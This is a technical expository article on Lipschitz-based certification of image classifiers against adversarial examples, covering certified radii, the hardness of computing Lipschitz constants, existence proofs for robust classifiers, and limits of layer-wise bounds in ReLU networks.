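# Limits of Lipschitz Bounds in Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples

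## Lipschitz certificates and the claim that their bounds are too restrictive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. Usually it is a photograph that looks the same as the original to a person, but is mislabelled by an image classifier that labelled the original correctly. For each input, a Lipschitz certificate gives a distance within which no alteration can change the classifier's answer. This mathematical guarantee rests on a known limit to how fast the classifier's output can change as its input changes.

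Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to find the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. Random noise is much less harmful. On small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hard to read, but the networks still classified about half of them correctly.

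Many defences followed, and new attacks soon overcame most of them. Huster, Chiang and Chadha argued in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) that, because this happened so regularly, the burden of proof now lies with the defender. A certificate is meant to meet that burden. They also claimed that the usual way of obtaining Lipschitz certificates rules out too many classifiers, which may be why the guarantees have stayed weak.

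### From a margin to a certified radius

Any guarantee against small changes needs a measure of size, and two are in common use. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all coordinates, which in an image are the pixels. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.1 has size 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, whereas turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) has size 1 in both.

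The classifiers in question compute one number per class, the class score, and answer with the class that scores highest. The margin $M$ is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Write $F(x)$ for the list of scores at input $x$. The Lipschitz constant of $F$, in the definition that Scaman and Virmaux (2018) use in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, is the smallest number $L$ for which

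$$\|F(x)-F(y)\|_2 \le L\,\|x-y\|_2 \quad\text{for all inputs } x, y.$$

"A Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier with Lipschitz scores, since the predicted class jumps at decision boundaries and so cannot be Lipschitz.

The step from here to a guarantee is short, and Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove it in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Suppose an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, and let $v$ be the resulting change in the list of scores. The lead of the winning class $t$ over a rival $j$ then changes by $v_t - v_j$, and

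$$|v_t - v_j| \;\le\; |v_t|+|v_j| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{v_t^2+v_j^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|v\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The worst case is the one where the winner's score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount, which is where the $\sqrt{2}$ comes from. No rival can catch up while the right-hand side is below the margin. The certified radius is therefore

$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

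With a margin of 0.5 and $L = 1$, the certified radius is 0.35. If the best upper bound anyone can compute for the same network's $L$ is 10, the certified radius drops to 0.035, although the network is just as hard to fool. Much of the dispute over Lipschitz certificates is about this gap between the true constant and the bound that can be computed.

For the maximum norm, with $L$ measured in that norm for both inputs and outputs, each score can change by up to $L$ times the size of the input change, so 2 replaces $\sqrt{2}$ and the same margin gives a radius of 0.25. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, gives the general formula. Huster and colleagues use a slightly finer test, computing a separate constant for the difference between each pair of scores and checking that the predicted class's score stays above every other.

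A large margin $M$ does not guarantee a large certified radius, because the radius also depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both $M$ and $L$ by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one photograph for two networks. In an ordinary network, the margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In a 1-Lipschitz network, which is built so that its Lipschitz bound is 1, the margin falls slowly enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

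A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable but useless. The standard measure of performance is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier both gets right and certifies to at least a stated radius. A network may also be hard to fool in practice even when there is no way to prove that it is robust.

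### Why practice relies on bounds

The formula needs a value for $L$. A neural network is a chain of layers, most of which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, add constants, and pass the result through a simple nonlinear function called an activation. If one function stretches distances by at most $k_1$ and the next by at most $k_2$, the two in sequence stretch them by at most $k_1k_2$; Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the short proof in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The common activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, never stretches anything, so its factor is 1. For a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_n$ this leaves

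$$L \;\le\; \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_n\| .$$

Here $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can lengthen a vector. In the Euclidean norm it equals the matrix's largest singular value, and in the maximum norm it equals the largest sum of absolute weights along any row. Both are easy to calculate. The product is the layer-wise bound, which Huster and colleagues call "atomic" and other authors call "trivial".

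Szegedy and colleagues had already bounded networks in this way in 2013, and they noted that although a small bound rules out adversarial examples, a large one does not show that any exist. Scaman and Virmaux explain why the product of the layers' bounds is usually larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. The network would reach that product only if, at every layer, the direction stretched most were aligned, after the activation, exactly with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions tend not to line up.

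Certificates use bounds on the Lipschitz constant because the constant itself is hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant below a given value is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on all networks unless P equals NP, which almost no one expects. The difficulty is already present in a network that only adds up ReLU units, $f(x)=\sum_r \mathrm{ReLU}(a_r\cdot x)$. Its constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding together some of the weight vectors $a_r$, and with $n$ units there are $2^n$ choices of which to add. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that the corresponding decision problem is NP-complete even for these networks, which are convex and in other respects easy to handle.

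Neither changing the norm nor accepting an approximate answer makes the computation easy in general. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extended the hardness of exact computation to every $p$-norm, including the maximum norm. For networks with three or more layers, even guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed factor of the true value is NP-hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) had earlier shown that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logical problems, the achievable factor in the maximum norm must grow almost in proportion to the size of the network. The problem is easier when inputs have few coordinates, but the running time of exact methods still increases steeply with each added coordinate. These are worst-case results, so one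 of the several existing exact methods may still work on a particular small network. But the results rule out a fast method that works on every network, which training would need because the Lipschitz constant has to be recomputed after every weight update.

A bound is safe only if it is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. The power method, a popular way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. Rounding in computer arithmetic can cause similar errors. Brau and colleagues describe a reference implementation whose flaws led it to certify 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded.

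### The constant, the bound and the permitted networks

In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that are easy to confuse: the true Lipschitz constant of a function, the bound computed from a network's weights, and the set of all networks whose bound stays below a chosen limit. Their simplest example is a chain of two units, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ followed by $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The layer-wise bound is a million, but the true constant is 0 because $y$ is never negative and $z$ is therefore always zero.

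They also prove that any ReLU network has an exact equivalent with an arbitrarily large layer-wise bound. Dividing all the weights that enter a unit by a positive number and multiplying those that leave it by the same number doesn't change the function, but it can make the bound grow without limit. The bound can therefore differ between networks that compute the same function and so have the same Lipschitz constant.

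Suppose a designer limits training to networks with a layer-wise bound of at most 1. Every function these networks compute has a true constant of at most 1, but some functions with such a constant may be missing. A better certification method applied after training cannot recover the missing functions, because training never had access to them. Proving that a function is missing requires showing that every network that computes or closely approximates it exceeds the limit, so finding one network with a loose bound is not enough. Huster and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the absolute value function $|x|$, which has a true constant of 1 but a layer-wise bound of at least 2 in the maximum norm for any ReLU network that computes it.

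The looseness of bounds on ordinary networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because training against a bound changes the weights. In a network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained in the usual way, the computed bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. After training with a penalty based on the bound, the ratio was 1.42. They estimated the true constant from the steepest slope they could find, so the real ratios may be somewhat lower. Kuang and colleagues argue that the plain layer-wise bound, with a suitable activation, can work better for training than more elaborate ones. Neither result shows whether the bounds exclude better networks, since a bound can be almost exact on the network that training found and still have ruled out a better one.

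### Other kinds of certificate

Lipschitz bounds have two main competitors. A verifier takes a finished network, one input and one radius, and tries to prove that no change within the radius alters the answer. A complete verifier always decides the question, at a cost that can grow exponentially with the network; an incomplete one is faster but may return "unknown". Progress is steady enough to support a yearly contest on scalability and speed, whose latest round Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaces a classifier with a majority vote over many copies of the input with random noise added, and the certified Euclidean radius grows with the size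 of the majority and the strength of the noise. It works with any underlying classifier, however large. The price is that the guarantee holds only with high probability and takes a great deal of computing: Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each photograph from the large ImageNet collection, and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. A Lipschitz certificate costs one ordinary run of the network and involves no chance. Its price falls earlier, on the choice of network, and that is the price Huster and colleagues thought too high. (Smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method in disguise, since averaging over noise limits how fast the vote can change, whatever the underlying classifier does.)

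### The 2018 argument

The case that Huster and colleagues make has four steps.

1. Strong Lipschitz classifiers exist. If examples of different classes always lie more than a distance $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ classifies all of them correctly and tolerates any change smaller than $c/2$. The distances they measured in two standard image collections would allow radii well beyond what anyone could then certify.
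2. The usual bounds exclude many such functions. A limit on the layer-wise bound also limits how often and how sharply a ReLU network can change slope, and a tighter bound computed over pairs of layers suffers from a milder form of the same problem.
3. Trained networks therefore underfit. In their experiments, certificates on training data were about as weak as certificates on test data, and neither larger networks nor longer training improved them much. They concluded that current methods suffer "much more from underfitting than overfitting".
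4. Richer families of networks should do better. The ideal is a family that can represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and come with a tight bound. Such networks should give strong guarantees at least on training data and, in the paper's words, "hopefully extend these to out-of-sample data".

The original claim is more cautious than this outline suggests, since it says only that the representational limits *may* be what holds the guarantees back. The caution is justified because each step in the argument could fail separately. A bound can exclude $|x|$ and many other functions without excluding every good classifier of handwritten digits, since a classifier only has to get the scores right where the data lie. Underfitting could also occur because training fails to find an excellent network within the permitted set. In that case, a richer family would help only if it were also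 easier to train.

The argument is least secure on new inputs. Huster and colleagues concede that the function in their existence proof, which measures the distance to the nearest stored example, would probably generalise poorly. They are optimistic because training and test certificates were similar. But they observed this in the restricted networks, which by their own account could not fit the training data well. A family flexible enough to fit the data may lose that similarity.

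## Existence proofs: how much robustness a Lipschitz classifier could certify

Huster and colleagues built a function directly from the data to prove that a classifier can be both correct and stable around most images in two standard collections. Weak guarantees for those images therefore can't be explained by images of different classes lying too close together for such a classifier to exist.

### A cone around every example

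Take a set of examples labelled +1 or −1, and suppose that any two examples with different labels lie more than a distance $c$ apart. With two classes a single score is enough. Its sign gives the predicted class, and the certified radius is the size of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant. The proof places a cone of height 1 and radius $c/2$ on every positive example, and the same cone upside down on every negative one:

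$$f(x)=\begin{cases}1-\frac{2}{c}\|x-x^+\| & \text{if } \|x-x^+\|<\frac{c}{2}\\[2pt] -1+\frac{2}{c}\|x-x^-\| & \text{if } \|x-x^-\|<\frac{c}{2}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the positive and negative examples nearest to $x$. No input can lie within $c/2$ of both, because the two examples would then be less than $c$ apart.

It remains to check how fast $f$ changes. Moving an input by a distance $s$ changes its distance to the nearest positive example by at most $s$, and likewise for the nearest negative one. So $f$ changes by at most $2s/c$ as long as the move does not lead from a positive cone into a negative one. For that last case, let $x$ lie in a positive cone at distance $a$ from its centre, and $y$ in a negative cone at distance $b$ from its centre. The centres are more than $c$ apart, so $a+\|x-y\|+b>c$, and therefore

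$$f(x)-f(y)=2-\tfrac{2}{c}(a+b)\;<\;2-\tfrac{2}{c}\bigl(c-\|x-y\|\bigr)=\tfrac{2}{c}\|x-y\| .$$

The function is thus $2/c$-Lipschitz. Its score at every example is 1 or −1, which gives a certified radius of $c/2$. The proof works in any norm because it uses only the triangle inequality. It also extends to more than two classes, using one such function per class to separate that class from all the others. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) had already interpreted the inverse of the Lipschitz constant as the size of a margin between classes.

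### From distances to radii

Huster and colleagues measured how far examples lie from the nearest example of another class in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each distance, some Lipschitz function could certify a radius of half that length.

| Collection and norm | Distance that 95% of examples reach | Possible radius | Common benchmark radius | Ratio |
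|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Euclidean | 4.06 | 2.03 | 1.58 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, maximum | 0.980 | 0.490 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 4.58 | 2.29 | 36/255 (0.141) | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, maximum | 0.392 | 0.196 | 8/255 (0.031) | 6 |

A Lipschitz classifier could in principle certify far more robustness on CIFAR-10 than existing methods do. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) reports that the best methods with deterministic guarantees still certified only about 60% of the dataset's images in the Euclidean norm.

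MNIST leaves much less room for larger certified radii, and in the maximum norm the possible radius is close to the upper limit of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every digit, and no classifier can certify two different digits beyond that radius. Radii this large may not be desirable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes MNIST digits altered so that people see a different digit, while the model keeps its original answer because the change is within its certified radius.

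The table leaves out the 5% of examples that have a closer neighbour in another class. With these values of $c$ the cone construction does not cover the whole collection. Dropping the 5% makes it work for the rest, but promises nothing for the examples dropped. A different function avoids the problem. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, subtract one distance from another. Up to a constant factor, their function is

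$$f(x)=\tfrac12\bigl(d(x,\mathcal X^-)-d(x,\mathcal X^+)\bigr),$$

where $d(x,\mathcal X^+)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest positive point and $d(x,\mathcal X^-)$ the distance to the nearest negative one. Neither distance can change faster than $x$ moves, so $f$ is 1-Lipschitz. At a positive example the second distance is zero, and the score is half the distance to the nearest negative point. Each example therefore gets a radius of half its own distance to the other class. The 5% get smaller radii than the table shows, but they get none at all only if identical images carry different labels.

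### How close the closest images are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), the final version of the same work, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues report the smallest distances between classes in four image datasets, measured in the maximum norm. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. For each dataset, they compared training images with each other and test images with training images.

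| Collection | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Certifying both images of a pair at radius $r$ requires a distance of more than $2r$ between them, and all four datasets meet this condition, but only after some cleaning. Yang and colleagues set aside three of the 73,257 SVHN training images, including two copies of one image, labeled 1 and 5. In Restricted ImageNet they set aside three images that appeared twice, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy images. In CIFAR-10 even the closest pair allows a radius of 0.106 in the maximum norm, more than three times the usual benchmark radius of 8/255, so the missing 5% are no obstacle at that benchmark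 radius.

Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such data, contrary to earlier suggestions that a trade-off is unavoidable. They acknowledge that their theorem concerns every image that could occur, whereas their measurements cover only the images in the collections. Closer pairs may exist but be too rare to have appeared there.

Another of their measurements makes separation look less informative. They assigned the labels at random and measured again. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but the average distance to the nearest such image barely moved, from 0.479 to 0.476. Even the randomly labelled collection is separated widely enough for a perfect certificate at 8/255. Separation in CIFAR-10 seems to reflect mainly how far any image lies from any other, and only slightly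 the difference between cats and trucks. (In MNIST the classes matter more: random labels cut the smallest distance from 0.737 to 0.231.)

### Decision boundaries and the loss function

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, object to the belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are less expressive, and quote the 2018 paper as an example. They first argue that any ordinary network has some finite Lipschitz constant $L$, and that dividing all its scores by $L$ produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same highest-scoring class at every input. The two networks therefore have the same decision boundary, accuracy and resistance to attack.

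This is correct, but Huster and colleagues did not need to make the claim it counters. Rescaling leaves the certified radii unchanged. It works even within the 2018 paper's restricted family, because dividing a ReLU network's last layer by the network's layer-wise bound reduces that bound to 1 without moving the boundary. Networks in that family can therefore represent any boundary that a ReLU network can, but how large a margin they can keep around it remains an open question.

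A second result does concern margins. The signed distance function of a decision boundary has an absolute value equal to the distance to the boundary and a sign that gives the class. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for any boundary, this function is 1-Lipschitz and its certificate at each input equals the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Leino proves a similar theorem. So using one constant for the whole input space need not weaken the certificates, provided that training can choose the function as well as the boundary.

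Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that for any finite set of points certified with local Lipschitz constants, which bound the rate of change only near a given input, another function certifies the same points with a global constant. Many researchers had expected otherwise and preferred local constants. Yang and colleagues used them because global constants seemed too restrictive, although the function in their own proof obeys the same bound everywhere.

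If suitable functions exist, trained networks may fall short of them because of the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The usual choice, cross-entropy, decreases as the margin grows, even on examples that the network already classifies correctly. An ordinary network can increase those margins by scaling up all its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so it has to trade margin at some examples against margin at others. Béthune and colleagues control this trade-off with a temperature $\tau$, which multiplies the scores before the loss is computed. At a high temperature, examples with a large margin contribute almost nothing, and training concentrates on those that are near the boundary or misclassified. At a low temperature, the loss is almost linear in the margin, and training maximises the average margin, with misclassified examples counted as negative.

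The function with the highest average can have very poor accuracy. Béthune and colleagues construct an example in which points of two classes alternate along a line, with gaps of 3 and 1. The function with the highest average classifies little more than half of the points correctly, although another 1-Lipschitz function classifies all of them correctly with a radius of 0.5.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, which held the architecture and training data fixed, a temperature of 8 gave 62.8% accuracy on new images, with 30.8% certified at a radius of 36/255 and 2.0% at 108/255. A temperature of 1 gave 51.0% accuracy, with 43.3% and 29.3% certified at those radii. At 0.25, accuracy fell to 40.6%, with 37.0% and 29.7% certified. The temperature also changed the gap between the share of images certified and the share that withstood an actual attack. At a temperature of 8, 52.5% of images withstood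 an attack of size 36/255, but only 30.8% were certified at that radius. At 0.25, the two figures were 39.5% and 37.0%. A weak certificate can therefore result from the loss, even when the permitted functions include one with a stronger certificate.

### From a function to a network

Some kinds of network may be unable to compute the cone function or the signed distance function, but one kind can come very close. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose units output the maximum-norm distance between their input and a stored vector, plus a constant. Such a network is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm whatever its weights. With two layers and one hidden unit per training example, it can compute the distance to the nearest example of each class, and so certify every training example within a radius of half its distance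 to the other classes.

Training did not produce a classifier like this. Zhang and colleagues trained a distance network on CIFAR-10 with an earlier method that aimed for a margin of 80/255, or 0.314. By the distances in the 2018 paper, the explicit construction would exceed that margin on at least 95% of the examples. The trained network reached it on 1.62% of the training images, and on fewer than 2.5% after much longer training. The network was smaller than the construction requires, but Zhang and colleagues attributed much of the shortfall to the training method, which replaced the maximum norm with a smoother one and so let the Lipschitz constant grow very large. A revised loss improved the results considerably.

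ReLU networks can also be robust around given points if they are large enough. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) shows that, for small radii, this takes the same number of parameters as merely fitting the labels, and that the number grows as the radius approaches the limit set by the separation of the data. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) proves that layer width need only grow with the logarithm of the number of examples. Both results concern actual robustness, and neither implies that a layer-wise bound on such a network would be small enough to certify that robustness.

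Leino identifies a limitation that remains even when the Lipschitz constant is known exactly. A ReLU network's score is made of flat pieces, while the set of points at a fixed Euclidean distance from a boundary curves around its corners. Consider a corner where $d$ flat faces meet at right angles, and a small cube just outside it whose side equals the desired radius. If the score follows the faces, the certificate fails throughout the cube, although only the points within one radius of the corner are vulnerable. Those points fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. A network can approximate the curve, but it needs extra units to do so.

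### Inputs away from the examples

The function from the 2018 proof is zero outside its cones, so it predicts no class there. The random-label measurement suggests that a typical test image would lie outside every cone. When labels are random, nine out of ten images have a different label from any given image, so the nearest differently labelled image is usually the nearest image of all. The distance to it averaged 0.475 for CIFAR-10 test images, but the cones reach only 0.196. Huster and colleagues expected their function to generalise poorly, and these distances give a concrete reason why it would.

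The difference of distances gives an answer almost everywhere. When it is built from training examples, however, it only copies the label of the nearest one, a rule that can need enormous numbers of examples when inputs have many coordinates. Yang and colleagues point out that their theoretical classifier is better because it measures distances to the full region of each class, which nobody knows. To show that ordinary networks could at least represent a robust solution, they trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network classified 99.99% of those images correctly under attack, while none of the networks they trained without the test images exceeded 53%.

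A network can have high certified accuracy on its training data even when the labels are random. An appendix to *Pay attention to your loss* reports an experiment with random labels on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. A small 1-Lipschitz network fitted 99.8% of the training labels and certified 91% of the training images at a radius of 36/255. On new images, its accuracy was 1%, the same as guessing, and its certified accuracy was zero.

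## Impossibility proofs: functions that layer-by-layer bounds exclude in ReLU networks

The functions in the existence proofs are useful to a designer only if some permitted network can compute or approximate them. Huster and colleagues proved that ReLU networks whose layer-wise bound stays below a limit cannot compute some very simple functions. Their proof is sound for the maximum norm, but their one-sentence extension to the Euclidean norm, the usual choice in practice, is wrong. Later results for that norm are weaker than they first appear.

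### The absolute value from two units

A ReLU network needs only two hidden units to compute the absolute value:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}x\right).$$

At any nonzero input, one unit outputs $|x|$ and the other outputs zero, so the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1. The layer-wise bound is 2 in both the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, a matrix's norm is its largest row sum of absolute weights, which is 1 for the column of weights and 2 for the row. In the Euclidean norm, each matrix has norm $\sqrt2$.

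The bound is too large because it assumes both units can pass on a change at the same time, which they never do. A tighter bound that considers the two layers together gives the correct value of 1, so a certificate based on the layer-wise bound is only half as large as it could be. To show that no other ReLU network computing this function has a smaller layer-wise bound, however deep, Huster and colleagues needed a quantity that must be small in every network with a small bound.

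### Intrinsic variability

Consider a function $f$ of one variable $t$ that consists of finitely many straight pieces. Its slope $f'$ changes only at the bends. The total variation of the slope, $V(f')$, is the sum of the sizes of all these changes. Huster and colleagues add the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends and call the result the intrinsic variability:

$$I(f') = V(f') + |f'(-\infty)| + |f'(\infty)| .$$

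A straight line of slope 1 has an intrinsic variability of $0+1+1=2$. The slope of $|t|$ jumps from −1 to 1, so its intrinsic variability is $2+1+1=4$.

The proof would fail without the end slopes. ReLU puts a bend in the straight line $t$, which raises the total variation from 0 to 1. It also flattens the left end, where the slope drops from 1 to 0, so the sum stays at 2.

The theorem applies to a ReLU network with a single output and a layer-wise bound of $k$ in the maximum norm. Along any straight line $x=b+tw$ in the input space, with $\|w\|_\infty=1$, the slope of the output as a function of $t$ has intrinsic variability at most $2k$. The proof works by tracing the line through the network.

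1. Each input coordinate is a linear function of $t$ with a slope of at most 1 in size, so its intrinsic variability is at most 2.
2. A unit in the next layer adds up such functions with weights $w_i$, plus a constant that does not affect the slope. By the triangle inequality, $I\bigl(\sum_i w_i f_i'\bigr)\le\sum_i |w_i|\,I(f_i')$. The absolute weights in a row add up to at most $\|W\|_\infty$, the maximum norm of the matrix. A layer therefore multiplies the largest intrinsic variability among its inputs by at most its own norm.
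3. ReLU never increases the intrinsic variability. Suppose the function dips below zero, entering with slope $-a$ and leaving with slope $b$. Its slope must change by at least $a+b$ on the way. ReLU replaces the dip with a flat stretch, so the slope goes from $-a$ to 0 to $b$, a change of exactly $a+b$. If instead the function drops below zero and never returns, ReLU leaves a single change of size $a$. The original slope had to get from $-a$ to some final value $s$, which contributes at least $|s+a|+|s|\ge a$.
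4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 for every layer gives at most $2\,\|W_1\|_\infty\cdots\|W_n\|_\infty\le 2k$.

The result does not depend on the network's width or depth. Since $|x|$ has an intrinsic variability of 4, every ReLU network that computes it has a layer-wise bound of at least 2 in the maximum norm, and the two-unit network attains this minimum.

### Zigzags and alternating examples

The gap grows with each additional bend. A zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, however many bends it has. If it has $m$ bends, each changes the slope by 2 and the two ends contribute 1 each, so the intrinsic variability is $2m+2$ and the layer-wise bound is at least $m+1$. With nine bends, the layer-wise bound is at least 10, so a certificate based on it can be at most a tenth as large as one based on the true constant.

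Smooth functions have the same problem. The slope of $\sin x$ goes from 1 to −1 and back in every full wave, a total variation of 4, so the layer-by-layer bound for a close approximation grows in proportion to the number of waves. Huster and colleagues point out that when a training objective rewards fitting such a function and also penalises the bound, the two goals conflict directly.

Real inputs, such as pixel values, are limited in range, so a network only has to copy the zigzag on some interval and can do anything outside it. It could flatten out there and save the end slopes. This does not help, because flattening is itself a change of slope. Let $s$ be the slope where the interval begins, which is 1 or −1, and let $e$ be the network's slope at the far left. That side then contributes at least

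$$|e|+|s-e|\;\ge\;|s|=1 ,$$

and the same holds on the right. The total is still at least $2m+2$.

A classifier has even more freedom, since it only has to get the scores right at the examples. The theorem still limits its certificates in some cases. Put $m+1$ examples on a line, each at distance 1 from the next, with alternating classes. To certify a radius $r$ at every example, a network with bound $k$ needs scores of size at least $kr$ with alternating signs. Between neighbours the score must therefore rise or fall by at least $2kr$, and somewhere along the way its slope must be at least that steep. The slope reverses $m-1$ times, which contributes at least $4kr$ each time, and each end contributes at least $2kr$. Altogether,

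$$4mkr\;\le\; 2k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\;\le\;\frac{1}{2m}.$$

The examples are far enough apart to allow a radius of 0.5. But with eleven of them, no ReLU network can use its layer-wise bound to certify a radius above 0.05 in the maximum norm.

With only two examples ($m=1$), the limit is 0.5, which is no stricter than the limit already set by the distance between them. The theorem therefore adds a restriction only where a straight line passes through, or close to, at least three examples of alternating class. Images in a dataset are unlikely to line up like this, so the theorem alone does not rule out a strong classifier for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

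Huster and colleagues offer some evidence that the limit matters on MNIST. They trained one network with the tighter paired-layer bound, and its intrinsic variability along one line through the input space exceeded $2k$. No network with a layer-wise bound of $k$ can compute that function, so training evidently led to a function that needs the extra freedom the paired-layer bound allows. The certificates were also better, but one line through one network cannot establish that the extra freedom improved them.

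### The error in the Euclidean extension

Huster and colleagues give a flawed argument for extending their limit to the Euclidean norm. They claim that a matrix's Euclidean norm never exceeds its maximum norm, and infer that a limit for the maximum norm is also a limit for the Euclidean norm. The claim is false, and the inference would not follow even if it were true.

The inequality is false even for a matrix with two entries. The column $\binom{1}{1}$ has maximum norm 1, because each row adds up to 1. It maps a number $t$ to the pair $(t,t)$, which has Euclidean length $\sqrt2\,|t|$, so the column's Euclidean norm is $\sqrt2$. The correct version, given in an appendix to *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019), is that the Euclidean norm of a matrix with $m$ rows is at most $\sqrt m$ times its maximum norm.

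Even if the inequality were true, it would only show that every network with a maximum-norm bound of at most $k$ also has a Euclidean bound of at most $k$. The Euclidean family would then contain the maximum-norm family and possibly many other networks, so a limit on what the maximum-norm family can compute would not restrict the Euclidean family.

Carrying the limit over requires the opposite comparison: the maximum norm of a matrix with $n$ columns is at most $\sqrt n$ times its Euclidean norm. For a network with $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, the limit of $2k$ becomes $2k\,n^{h/2}$. With three hidden layers of 100 units, that is $2000k$. The limit grows with network size, so it excludes no functions when size is unrestricted. No better argument could change this, because *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) proved that ReLU networks with a Euclidean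 layer-wise bound of 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, given enough width and depth.

With only one hidden layer, however, there is a genuine Euclidean limit. Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions Using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, consider $f(t)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i t+b_i)$. Unit $i$ can change the slope of $f$ only once, by $|u_iw_i|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

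$$V(f')\;\le\;\sum_i|u_iw_i|\;\le\;\|u\|_2\,\|w\|_2\;\le\; k .$$

The absolute value has a total variation of 2, so it again needs a bound of at least 2. A zigzag with $m$ bends needs a bound of at least $2m$. For more than one bend, this is stricter than the minimum of $m+1$ that holds at every depth in the maximum norm. A version of this inequality holds for every $p$-norm. Huster and colleagues used a single hidden layer of 500 units in their first Euclidean experiments, so a representational limit did apply to those networks, but not for the reason the paper gives.

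### Slope that later layers cannot restore

Anil, Lucas and Grosse identified a different obstacle, gradient attenuation, which affects Euclidean networks of any depth. ReLU can bend a function only by sending some inputs through its flat part, where the slope is zero. If all the network's matrices have norm at most 1, later layers cannot amplify the remaining slope to make up for the loss.

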